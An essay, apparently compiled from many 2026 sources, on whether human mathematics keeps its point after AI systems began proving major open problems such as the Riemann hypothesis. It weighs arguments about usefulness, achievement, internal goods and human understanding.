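# Human intellectual work after superhuman AI: the case of mathematics, and the claim that survival comes first

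## The question and where AI stands in mathematics

In 2026, artificial intelligence systems solved dozens of mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and one that had been open for 167 years. Mathematicians now disagree about what is left for them to do. The same question applies to every kind of intellectual work, from medicine to law to history. Once machines do this work better than any person, will people go on doing it, whether or not they are paid, and would they have a good reason to?

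Mathematics makes a good test because machines overtook people there early. The blogger djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that a few years ago people mocked the best language models for failing to multiply reliably. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high schoolers. Less than a year later, AI was settling well-known research problems. Machines surpassed people at board games even earlier, but Go is a contest between people, who can keep playing each other however strong the machines become. As djbinder points out, a theorem stays proved, so a mathematician whose problem has been solved by a machine cannot simply carry on as a Go player can.

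Results in mathematics are also checkable. Other people can find out whether a proof is right, whereas critics could argue indefinitely over whether a machine's history of Rome is any good. Much of the work also has no immediate use. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, though he expects some to follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas. People have always had reasons to do mathematics besides its usefulness, and the case for continuing has to rest on those, since a cheaper supplier of results would largely remove the practical reason.

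People who argue over whether mathematics will "survive" often mean different things by the word. In the most modest sense, mathematics survives if people still do it. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), an essay for students, compares mathematics to dancing and speaking. It treats a world where people exist but only machines do mathematics as hardly possible, just like a world where people exist but only machines dance.

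Mathematics survives as a profession if someone pays people to do it. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch observe in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that donors' endowments for academic mathematics fund a noticeable share of mathematical posts, and that universities generally cannot spend this money on anything else. People in these posts might keep their salaries even if machines did all the research.

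Survival as a contribution is more demanding, since it requires people to produce results that machines would not have produced without them. In a remark reprinted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), Aaronson says he does not expect that "I'll ever again prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove ...".

The last question is whether the work is still worth doing, regardless of who else can do it or who pays for it. *The Dialectical Theorem*, by the mathematicians Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich (2026), recalls that Abraham Lincoln broke off his law studies and stayed at his father's house until he could give any proposition in six books of Euclid at sight. He earned no money from this and added nothing to geometry, but he wanted to know what it meant to demonstrate something, and he thought the time well spent.

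### Theorems, proofs and computer checks

A proof is a chain of logical steps from accepted statements to a new one, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes (whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and the number itself divide) takes only a few steps. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The result's prime factors must therefore all be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

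A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. A proof turns it into a theorem, while a single counterexample, a case where the statement fails, refutes it.

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of prose and formulas, and they leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, which is how errors get through. In a computer-checked proof, the author, human or machine, spells out every step in a formal language, and a program tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Most of this year's checked results use a language called Lean. All Lean proofs have to pass through one small program, the kernel. A bug there could let a false proof through, so Lean's developers recommend also running proofs through several other checkers, in the hope that no two of them share the same bug. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner describes how he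 built one of these checkers and proved it correct.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it. That match is the first of four conditions listed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formal mathematics.) The others are that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the intended statement, and that the checkers accept the proof. A proof that meets all four is correct, but there may be no human who understands it, because the procedure doesn't require anyone to follow the argument.

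That gap matters because proving things is only part of what mathematicians do. Some mainly solve problems that have already been stated. Others build theories, inventing the definitions and frameworks in which questions arise and hard questions sometimes become easy. Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), contrasts Niels Henrik Abel with Évariste Galois. The quadratic formula solves every equation of degree two using arithmetic and a square root, and similar, longer formulas exist for degrees three and four. Abel proved that no such general formula exists for degree five or higher. Galois explained why by attaching to each equation a group of symmetries, the ways of swapping its solutions that preserve the algebraic relations between them. He showed that the structure of this group determines whether a formula exists. Abel had settled the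 question, yet Klainerman notes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten his original proof, while Galois's groups transformed algebra.

The profession has tended to reward mathematicians who solve problems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis writes that he made his name by resolving a classical conjecture in his area, and that one of his own definitions was the key to doing so. He calls himself, as the solver, a "social parasite" on the better mathematician he had been when he wrote the definitions.

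### The record in 2026

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about unit distances that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The conjecture concerns how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* explains. Arranging the points in a suitable grid gives a number of equal distances that grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that have more equal distances than the grid, by a factor that grows like a power of n. Erdős had offered a $300 prize for the problem and raised it to $500 in 1995, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). OpenAI described the result as the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield.

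Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's Claude Fable model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems at once.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) concludes that it can, by forming a singularity in finite time. The work took 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model, according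 to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), and the proof has passed a check in Lean. By OpenAI's account in Simon Willison's post *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof in about 88 hours and another model formalized it in 17 more. Willison also describes a dispute over priority. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for almost a year, with heavy use of AI, and had made a breakthrough in mid-August. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved Millennium problems.

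On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Olle Häggström, in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026), recognized several of them as problems in percolation theory, the study of random networks, that he had tried and failed to solve in the 1990s and early 2000s. Gavin Leech, Lucca Fraser and Peli Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through the numbers:

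- The manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%.
- A complete Lean proof accompanies 42% of the results.
- Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples. Most are general proofs.
- Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000.
- OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which they consider normal for research at this level.

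The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made no progress on more than nine in ten. This counters the slogan that AI has "solved" mathematics, though no human mathematician has ever come close to that success rate on problems of this kind.

The best known result came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a simple estimate. The proof consists of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, and on 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which has also passed its checks. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, but hardly anyone can yet explain why it is true. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the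 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of AI, reduces the theorem to thirteen statements in classical language but does not yet prove any of them outright.

djbinder writes that by early December, AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, which was unprecedented in the history of science. But somebody has already posed every open problem, so solving even many of them cannot show whether AI is good at finding new questions or at the kind of work Galois did.

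### Two kinds of superhuman AI

In mathematics, superhuman AI means AI that does every part of research better than any person, including choosing questions, making definitions and explaining results. Current systems have outperformed people mainly at solving stated problems. Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields Medalist, predicts that they will surpass people at the other parts within a few years. Klainerman calls this forecast irresponsible.

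Even if Tsimerman is right, people might still be of use. Kyler Siegel, a mathematician at the University of Southern California, separates two possibilities, which Yang, Mulat and Chen (2026), in *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians*, write as inequalities:

- Type 1: humans < AI < humans + AI
- Type 2: humans < AI = humans + AI

With type 1, AI outperforms any person, but a person working with AI outperforms AI alone. Mathematicians become something like project managers, who supply direction while AI does most of the technical work. With type 2, adding a person doesn't help, and AI runs long research programmes with little or no guidance. Chess has already gone through both stages. In the early "centaur" tournaments, which Koberda and Kontorovich mention, teams of one human and one computer played each other. Computers soon became so strong that a team tended to lose whenever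 its human overruled the computer.

This year's results differ in how much human guidance they needed. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude towards the Riemann hypothesis, while most of October's results came from a single prompt. Leo Torres points out this contrast in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). For many problems, people already do no more than pick the problem, but an expert's guidance seems to have mattered a good deal for the hardest one so far.

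Koberda and Kontorovich assume the type 2 case, which they call the Solved Axiom: if a person working with AI can solve a problem, AI can solve it alone. They then extend the axiom so that AI also explains its results better than any person, poses better questions, and runs its own research faster than any human team. Neither believes the axiom holds today. They grant it for the sake of argument, because a case for human mathematicians that holds under the worst assumption does not depend on forecasts about AI.

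By definition, the wide form of the axiom rules out survival as a contribution, because it makes human researchers unnecessary for new theorems. It does not settle whether people would still do mathematics, whether anyone would pay them, or whether the work would be worth doing.

All of this assumes that humans will survive. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kontorovich sets extinction aside because the question of how many humans would be research mathematicians is moot if there are no humans. That is reasonable if extinction is certain or nobody can do anything about it. But if it is merely possible, and people can make it less likely, then effort spent on saving mathematics could have gone into preventing extinction. Aaronson wants his colleagues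 to press the AI companies about both the future of mathematics and the risk of a catastrophe for civilization, but he considers preventing the catastrophe much more consequential. This raises the question of how much the future of a discipline should matter while human survival is in doubt.

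## Arguments that superhuman AI makes intellectual work pointless

How much anyone should give up for the sake of mathematics depends on what there would be left to save. If mathematics becomes pointless for people once machines do it better, the answer is very little. The mathematician John Baez was surprised when an interviewer turned out to fear this about a career in mathematics, as he recounts in Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026). Others find the conclusion hard to avoid. They reason roughly like this:

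1. AI will do all intellectual work better than any person.
2. The point of intellectual work lies in its results, or in being the one who gets them.
3. So human effort at this work will lose its point.

The argument applies to intellectual work whether or not anyone pays for it. It also depends on the rarely stated assumption that effort has no point unless some result depends on it. A person is redundant once no result depends on their effort, and much of the disagreement is about how bad redundancy would be.

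### Will AI do all of the work better?

Michael Harris reports in *Knowledge Collapse*, published in Boston Review, that mathematicians have been passing around a syllogism: AI solved Go, Go is a game, mathematics is also a game, therefore AI will solve mathematics. The syllogism is invalid because a machine that masters one game need not master another.

Tsimerman bases his argument on how fast AI is improving. In an interview for the August issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, he guessed, with wide uncertainty, that AI would be better than people at proving things in perhaps two years and at every aspect of mathematics in about five. He also said that being a mathematician would be "not a profession anymore", a remark O'Toole (2026) quoted in *Candidate for melancholy quotation of the year*. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before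 Anyone Else* (2026), published in July, Tsimerman said AI would do mathematics better than mathematicians in two years.

Doubters tend to answer by naming something AI cannot yet do. Tsimerman told Understanding AI that people first said a machine that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that a machine that could do contest problems would never do research. This year's record supports his point. In early 2026, in Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt*, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said that models had not really solved problems that required creativity, and could not do any task that takes a person six months. By August he had conceded a major bet about what AI could do, according to *The end of the age of heroes*, a post by the economics blogger Noah Smith on Noahpinion. In September, Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, said the remaining weaknesses were in intuition, theory-building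 and finding the right questions. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, sorted the results up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Only about a fifth of OpenAI's October results were counterexamples, though many of the others may well be new applications of known techniques.

The limit of what AI can do in mathematics has moved several times, but it could still stop moving. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI thinks mathematicians pay too little attention to the pace and direction of AI progress. But he also told Understanding AI that the evidence so far is consistent with AI's ability to produce new ideas either having a limit or not.

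It would help to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence that AI is superhuman. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) recounts that Tsimerman once asked his doctoral adviser, Peter Sarnak, what an AI would have to do to change his mind. Sarnak has since proposed a test in which a prover that has seen none of the existing literature must decide whether the Ramanujan conjecture, in its original form, is correct. He expects the machine to fail. This year's results are no evidence either way, because the models behind them had learned from the human literature. But the test is too strict, because AI only has to outperform mathematicians who can use the existing literature to be superhuman, and no person could pass the test without it. Pierre Deligne, who proved the conjecture in 1974, relied on theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built.

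Gamburd also reports a fairer test from the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers. Gowers wants to see theorems proved by methods that are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight, which human mathematicians occasionally manage.

### Klainerman's doubts

Klainerman, writing in October, thinks Tsimerman's forecast rests on a mistake about what mathematics consists of. Tsimerman calls mathematics a closed system. Klainerman thinks it looks closed only if you reduce it to famous problems in established fields, where the questions and concepts already exist and AI can search the literature, combine techniques and try routes to a proof. He sees no evidence that AI can create concepts and theories. Descartes's coordinates, for instance, turned geometry into algebra and helped prepare the way for calculus, though when he introduced them they might have seemed to offer only new proofs of old theorems.

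Klainerman gives two reasons why the gap might last. Developers train a model by adjusting it to improve some score, and he asks what score would have led anyone to calculus, or from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He also points out that models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that produced them.

The point about finished texts is weak, because models have learned to find new proofs even though published proofs also leave out the false starts and hunches. They did so partly through feedback on their own attempts, which Klainerman acknowledges in a note. The point about scores is stronger, because a proof checker can check a proof instantly and nothing comparable exists for definitions. Gamburd adds that training does not use readers' opinions of whether a proof is legible. Still, a good definition has effects that a machine could measure, such as shortening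 the proofs of known theorems, so a developer might find a usable score, though nobody has shown that this would be enough to produce another Galois.

Klainerman wrote before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it is worth going through what has changed since.

He said that the significance of AI's results depends first on whether the proofs are correct. That question is settled for the Riemann hypothesis and for the October results that came with complete Lean proofs.

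He also called the complete delegation of theorem proving "a prospect still far from today's reality". That claim is harder to defend after November, but Alpöge had guided Claude for months, and OpenAI's model made no progress on most of the problems it tried.

The newer results give almost no evidence about whether AI can develop new concepts, because they answer questions that people had already asked, a setting Klainerman considers favourable to AI. He notes that a proof can succeed through a new idea, a powerful extension of existing methods, or sheer computation, and nobody yet understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis well enough to say which it used. His favourite example from fluid dynamics also still holds. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes solution uses a specially designed external force, and he thinks it reveals little about real fluids. The question he regards as foundational is whether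 flows stay smooth for all time outside some exceptional set of starting conditions, and it remains open.

So the premise is well supported for solving stated problems, but is still a forecast for other mathematical work. Gowers (2026), in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, expects AI to overtake people at theory-building and definitions too. He thinks this might happen within two or three years, but doesn't rule out that people will be doing interesting AI-assisted mathematics for much longer. Even if it takes twenty years, that only delays the conclusion, so a lasting objection has to address the other premise.

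### Usefulness

Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, doubts that mathematicians agree on their value to society, or even on whether their goal is to discover new mathematics or to help people understand it. The premise that the point of mathematics lies in its results therefore needs defending, and people have defended at least three versions of it.

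The simplest argument starts from the idea that intellectual work is worth doing because it is useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this idea further than most in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he describes two levels of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, but people still do things with a purpose in their free time, such as exercising to stay fit, raising their children, and studying because they want to know something. In deep redundancy, machines can provide those benefits too. A drug could keep you fit, and a sufficiently advanced technology might put knowledge directly into your brain.

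In shallow redundancy, a mathematician loses her job but still does mathematics in the evenings, perhaps to keep her mind sharp or to find out whether a statement is true. In deep redundancy, she could achieve both without doing mathematics.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher would welcome the end of most paid work, which he considers bad for many people. But he worries that machines may also cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, including the discovery of truths about it. Someone who spends her life on a problem that a machine has already solved plays no part in humanity's discovery of the answer. Danaher's preferred solution relies heavily on games as the philosopher Bernard Suits understood them, in which people choose obstacles they could have avoided.

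Both books describe the loss of instrumental value, the value something has because of what it leads to. Neither author concludes that life would be worthless. Bostrom's list of what could survive includes activities that people do for their own sake, and things you have to do yourself because someone cares that you are the one doing them. For example, your grandmother may want you to play the piano at her birthday, even if someone else could play better.

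Pure mathematics has less to lose from superhuman AI, since practical use was never the main reason for doing it. Noahpinion points out that scientists who treat mathematics as an input to their work gain a powerful tool. Someone interviewed by Scientific American isn't worried about AI making the breakthroughs, since "I just want to know the answers". For someone like that, the point of mathematics is the results, and superhuman AI would produce more of them.

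Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, predicts that no human will need to understand the new mathematics. AIs will use it to do science, other AIs will turn the science into engineering, and firms that employ people to understand what is going on will lose to firms that don't. He may well be right about firms, but people living in the world he describes, full of devices that nobody understands, would have their own reason to understand some of it, which is to judge whether they want it. That use of understanding is harder to hand over to AI, because even if a machine explains the world to people, they still have to understand it themselves.

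### Achievement

Kirwin Hampshire, quoted in Noahpinion, wrote of a "profound spiritual crisis" after OpenAI announced its ten solutions in August. For him, learning mathematics is closely tied to discovering and creating it, and he asks whether writers would go on writing if a library already contained every possible book. His complaint is about losing the chance to achieve something, not about usefulness.

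Whether he really has depends on what an achievement is. The best-known recent account is by the philosopher Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015). On her view, an achievement has a process and a product. The process has to be difficult, meaning it takes a lot of effort, and has to cause the product competently, so that success isn't just luck. The product may be worthless in itself. Nobody needs a person to be standing on top of a mountain, but climbing it can still be a great achievement.

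This account does not require the product to be new. People who climb Everest today achieve something, even though Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit in 1953. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who disproves the unit distance conjecture without looking at the model's disproof has achieved something very difficult, and her work is no less hard because the model did it in May.

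The account also fits the way people now use AI. Someone who types in a problem and receives a proof hasn't made much effort, so the proof is hardly their achievement. Alpöge's months of guiding Claude are a better candidate for an achievement, at least for the parts where he knew what he was doing and why.

Tsimerman's childhood offers an example. According to Quanta Magazine, he got most of the problems in the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad wrong in seventh grade. Afterwards he walked to the University of Toronto, found a blackboard, and worked for hours on a geometry problem he had missed until he solved it. He says he was "super happy", even though the contest was over and whoever set the problem already knew the answer.

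Difficulty may be enough to make something an achievement, but most people admire some achievements more than others that were just as difficult. Finding a cure for a disease seems greater than completing a crossword that took as much effort, and the first proof of a theorem seems greater than the fifth. If a good part of an achievement's greatness comes from what it adds to the world, superhuman AI takes that part away. The difficulty and the satisfaction of overcoming it remain, but a mathematician who hoped to be another Galois has still lost something real. Bradford's account shows that this loss is partial, but can't show that it is small.

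Effort may also not mean the same thing when AI can supply the answer immediately. A climber on a mountain with a cable car knows that everyone at the top could have ridden up. Many people still climb such mountains, so the cable car doesn't destroy the appeal, but it makes optional an effort that used to be necessary.

### Winning

Tsimerman wrote in May that many people enjoy mathematics mainly as problem-solving, and that if this disappears, many of them "might not want to do it anymore". He has been frank about his own motives, telling Quanta Magazine that truth and beauty matter when you are zoomed out, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". He retired from contests after a perfect score at the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad, reasoning that he could only spoil his record.

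Tsimerman's remark is a prediction about what people will want, and it could be true even if the work keeps all its value. It also covers more than winning, since in the longer version that Noahpinion quotes, he lists the challenge, the process, resolving confusions and finding strategies among the things he enjoys. People can still have all of these after a machine has solved a problem, as long as they don't look at the solution.

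Superhuman AI does take away the chance to be the first to know something. People can still compete with each other without that chance, as they do in chess. Zeilberger (2026), in *Opinion 196*, welcomes the machines' superiority and expects perhaps fifty professional "math grandmasters" to compete in tournaments while everyone else does mathematics for fun in their spare time. But a tournament winner would only have beaten the other contestants, not told the world something no one had known, as Andrew Wiles did when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s.

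GPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem that Gowers was fond of and had thought hard about. He found this strange and not very pleasant, but he was also pleased to see the problems solved, and he compares these mixed feelings to those he has when another mathematician solves a problem before him. He would be sad to see his way of life disappear, but he doesn't think this is a good argument for keeping theorems attached to people's names, since that would mean doing mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of the population enjoys it. He observes that most stars have no name, which doesn't seem to be a problem for astronomy.

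Noahpinion makes a similar argument about heroes. Mathematicians stand to lose the knowledge that their rare talent removes a bottleneck for everyone else, but most people never have that knowledge about themselves. Truck drivers and financial advisers find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies.

A reader replied under the post that ordinary people can be heroes on a small scale by being good at something their neighbours can't do, and that technology has been removing these positions for a long time. The reader's father was an anonymous employee of a failing company, but he was also the local authority on identifying birds. When he was old and ill, strangers at a nature preserve recognized him and approached him with reverence. Apps can now identify birds. The reader's argument seems right, and it extends the problem beyond mathematics, but it doesn't show that watching birds has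 become pointless.

### The oracle

All three versions treat mathematics as a matter of getting answers. Tsimerman imagines an oracle, a machine that instantly reports whether any statement is true. This thought experiment is a good way to find out how much of a mathematician's day is spent getting answers.

A completely general oracle is impossible. As Klainerman recalls, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is provable. But nobody has shown that people are free of this limit either, and an oracle that answered only the questions mathematicians ask would change their lives just as much.

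A theorist looking for the right definition writes down a candidate and tests it. She asks whether it has any nontrivial examples, and whether the product of two objects with the property also has it. Today each question might take her an afternoon or a month, and by struggling with it she learns what is wrong with the definition. The oracle answers immediately, so she can go through dozens of candidates in a morning.

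She doesn't have to look for proofs either, because she can extract them from a machine that only answers "true" or "false". Suppose that proofs are written with 100 different symbols. She asks whether her theorem has a proof of at most 10,000 symbols that starts with one of the first 50 of these. Each answer lets her halve the remaining candidates, so she knows the first symbol after at most seven questions. She finds each later symbol the same way, so the whole proof takes at most 70,000 questions, plus a few to establish its length.

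By the afternoon she has a definition that passes every test and a proof of the theorem she wanted, but she may have no idea why any of it works. Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* replays an interview in which Strogatz expects something like this from real machines, with people "sitting there with our mouth open". In the same programme, the mathematician Emily Riehl says that a true-or-false oracle would not satisfy mathematicians.

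The theorist is left with deciding what to ask, working out why the answers are what they are, and telling other people. For some mathematicians, this was always the main part of the work. Bessis considers his second-best result to be a theorem that takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. An oracle could have supplied that proof, but he would still have had to see what the preliminaries should be.

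Superhuman AI would go further than the oracle, since it would also explain the proofs. Litt has imagined this as a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides. In the passage that Understanding AI quotes, he says that a mathematician who walked in would be unbelievably excited and would immediately start asking about famous conjectures and their own pet obsession. Litt himself would probably react that way, but Tsimerman might see that every problem had been solved and leave. Even an excited visitor would miss out on something, because people often learn which ideas matter by trying and failing to solve problems without them.

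The machine might also choose better questions than people do. Borretti predicts that a person who chooses problems for the AI will eventually get worse results than one who gives it a proof checker and pays the bill. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to remain useful as a director of research. It is a weaker reply to Braverman (2026), who wants mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to mathematics instead of what will happen to it (*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*). If I want to know why there are infinitely many primes, a machine may be able to suggest a deeper question, but its answer to that question won't satisfy my curiosity about the original one.

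### The collapse of the community

Even if the defenders of mathematics are right that the work keeps its value when no result depends on it, people might still stop doing it. Gowers considers this the main danger. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, he has been describing a version of mathematics without mathematicians since 1999.

He asks readers to imagine a pandemic that kills all mathematicians and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but no one would know how to use them, and reviving the tradition would take decades. He then replaces the pandemic with AI that leaves people unwilling to spend the years it takes to become an expert. After a decade or two, the literature might be vastly larger, with no community that understands any part of it.

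Doctoral students learn research by extending other people's work, which AI can now do for them. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that AI is mining the supply of good open problems in a "non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour of someone's project can prompt others to try to finish it first. People will stop sharing their ideas if they fear this. Something similar has happened on a small scale without AI, when William Thurston proved theorems about foliations so fast that other mathematicians left the subject.

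Gowers would respond by changing what mathematicians admire. If one person gets an AI to solve a famous problem with a single prompt, and another digests the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it, the second should get most of the credit. Research mathematicians might come to select from a vast amount of machine-made mathematics and write good books about it. But Gowers also raises the objection that a future ChatGPT might be able to chat briefly with a reader about their tastes and write the perfect textbook just for them. His only answer is that mathematics as a collective endeavour would be lost if everyone learned alone.

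Borretti is more pessimistic, because he thinks people need an audience. When AI took over programming, he consoled himself that he could still write code for pleasure in his free time. He does, but the conversation around programming has decayed. People who used to discuss compilers now discuss how to manage AI agents, and he wonders whether anyone would care if he designed a new programming language. He concludes that very few people can keep up an activity for long on intrinsic motivation alone.

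His own case is evidence both for and against the argument, since he says he is still writing code. He also describes a lack of company, which a few hundred people who care about each other's programming languages would solve without having to be better than the machines.

Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) offers some reassurance from history. States began paying for pure research only in the seventeenth century. Before and after that, scientists supported themselves however they could: Archimedes through military engineering, Fermat through law, and Newton through his post at the Royal Mint. They shared a community of peers, which survived large changes in who paid and in what counted as good work. This history shows that a scientific community can survive the loss of its funding, but not that it can survive when it is no longer useful, because in all those centuries only people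 could do science.

The fear of collapse is also hard to reconcile with the argument that mathematics would become pointless. If it had become pointless, losing the mathematicians would matter little. Gowers wants to prevent the collapse because he thinks the shared understanding is worth having, so his worry is a reason to look after the community.

Gregory Conti extends the worry to everyone. He teaches politics at Princeton and is editor-at-large of the magazine Compact, which published his *Big Tech's War on Human Achievement* in July. As Klainerman summarizes him, Conti fears that AI will destroy the opportunities for achievement through which people develop their abilities and find a vocation, and that they will lose their reasons to strive, which would be worse than losing their jobs.

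Klainerman replies that this assumes machines will exhaust what is worth doing. Every solved problem can suggest new questions, and if robots do the chores, people will have more time for learning, art and public service. The point about new questions helps only if machines don't answer them first, so it depends on Klainerman's doubts about AI, but the point about free time doesn't depend on those doubts. As he says, neither leisure nor economic necessity guarantees a meaningful life.

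A better answer to Conti might start from the fact that students already strive at things others can do far better, which make up nearly all of their work for the first fifteen years. But many of them accept this because they hope to surpass their teachers one day. Superhuman AI would remove that hope, at least where results are concerned, and nobody knows how many people would study for years without it.

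## Arguments that mathematics is worth doing for its own sake

People who argue against human mathematics assume that effort is pointless unless some result depends on it. Their opponents answer that doing mathematics is valuable for its own sake, apart from anything it leads to (philosophers call this final value). But people could claim this about anything, even counting blades of grass, so anyone who claims it for mathematics has to explain what the value consists of.

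### Internal goods

In *The Nature of the Virtues*, an excerpt from *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre (1981) imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn it but badly wants candy. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for a weekly game and another 50 cents' worth for winning, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child tries to win, but also has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. MacIntyre hopes that the child will eventually come to care about what chess itself offers, such as its particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, which he can't get by cheating.

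Candy is an external good, like money and fame, because there are always other ways to get it. The skill and imagination used in chess are internal goods, which people can have only by playing chess or a game very like it. MacIntyre thinks that only people with experience of an activity can recognize its internal goods. He adds that external goods usually belong to somebody, so when one person has more, others have less. Everyone who takes part in an activity shares in its internal goods, as when W. G. Grace found a new way of batting and enriched cricket for all cricketers.

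MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity with internal goods and its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people extend their abilities and their ideas of what the activity is for. He excludes tic-tac-toe, planting turnips and bricklaying, but includes chess, farming, architecture, physics and the work of historians. Mathematics seems to fit the definition just as well.

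An old puzzle illustrates the internal goods of proving a theorem. A chessboard has 64 squares, and a domino covers two neighbouring ones. If you cut off two diagonally opposite corners, can you cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes? You might try for an hour, fail every time, and suspect that it's impossible but not see why. Then you notice that every domino covers one black and one white square, so 31 dominoes must cover 31 of each. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work.

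Any credit you get for this proof is an external good. The internal goods include learning to look for something all the arrangements have in common, seeing an hour of confusion resolve, and being able to tell how good the proof is, which is hard for anyone who has never been stuck on the problem. If you ask an AI for the proof and hand it in to win a prize, you are like the cheating child. But if you just want to know whether the dominoes fit, asking an AI isn't cheating, because you weren't after the internal goods.

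Superhuman AI would still take away one reason to have mathematicians. MacIntyre counts both the excellence of the work and the life of a painter as internal goods of portrait painting. If machines write better proofs than any person, the world will no longer need mathematicians to get excellent proofs, but people will still have to do mathematics themselves to live a mathematician's life.

These claims are also hard for outsiders to check, because only participants can judge them, and participants disagree. Windows on Theory maintains that nobody would stay in mathematics without finding the process satisfying, whatever else motivates them. Tsimerman, who knows that process well, expects many of his colleagues to lose interest. Both could be right if the process satisfies people partly because it leads to new discoveries.

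### Human understanding

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston asked what mathematicians accomplish and answered, "What we are producing is human understanding." He was also defending himself against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this context.

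One of Thurston's examples is the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought this was because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and the calculation didn't help them. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He also noticed that people new to computers might print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list.

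The domino puzzle is a small example of the same difference. A computer can settle it by trying every arrangement, and its answer will be as certain as the one from the colour argument. But the colour argument also works on a board with a million squares along each side, where no computer could try every arrangement.

Thurston thinks that understanding something involves much more than following each step of a proof. He lists seven ways of thinking about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, and what you see when you look at the graph through ever stronger microscopes. He remembers working to absorb each one and reconcile it with the others, and he sees no reason for the list ever to stop. If he is right, people can keep improving their understanding of a theorem long after a person or an AI has proved it.

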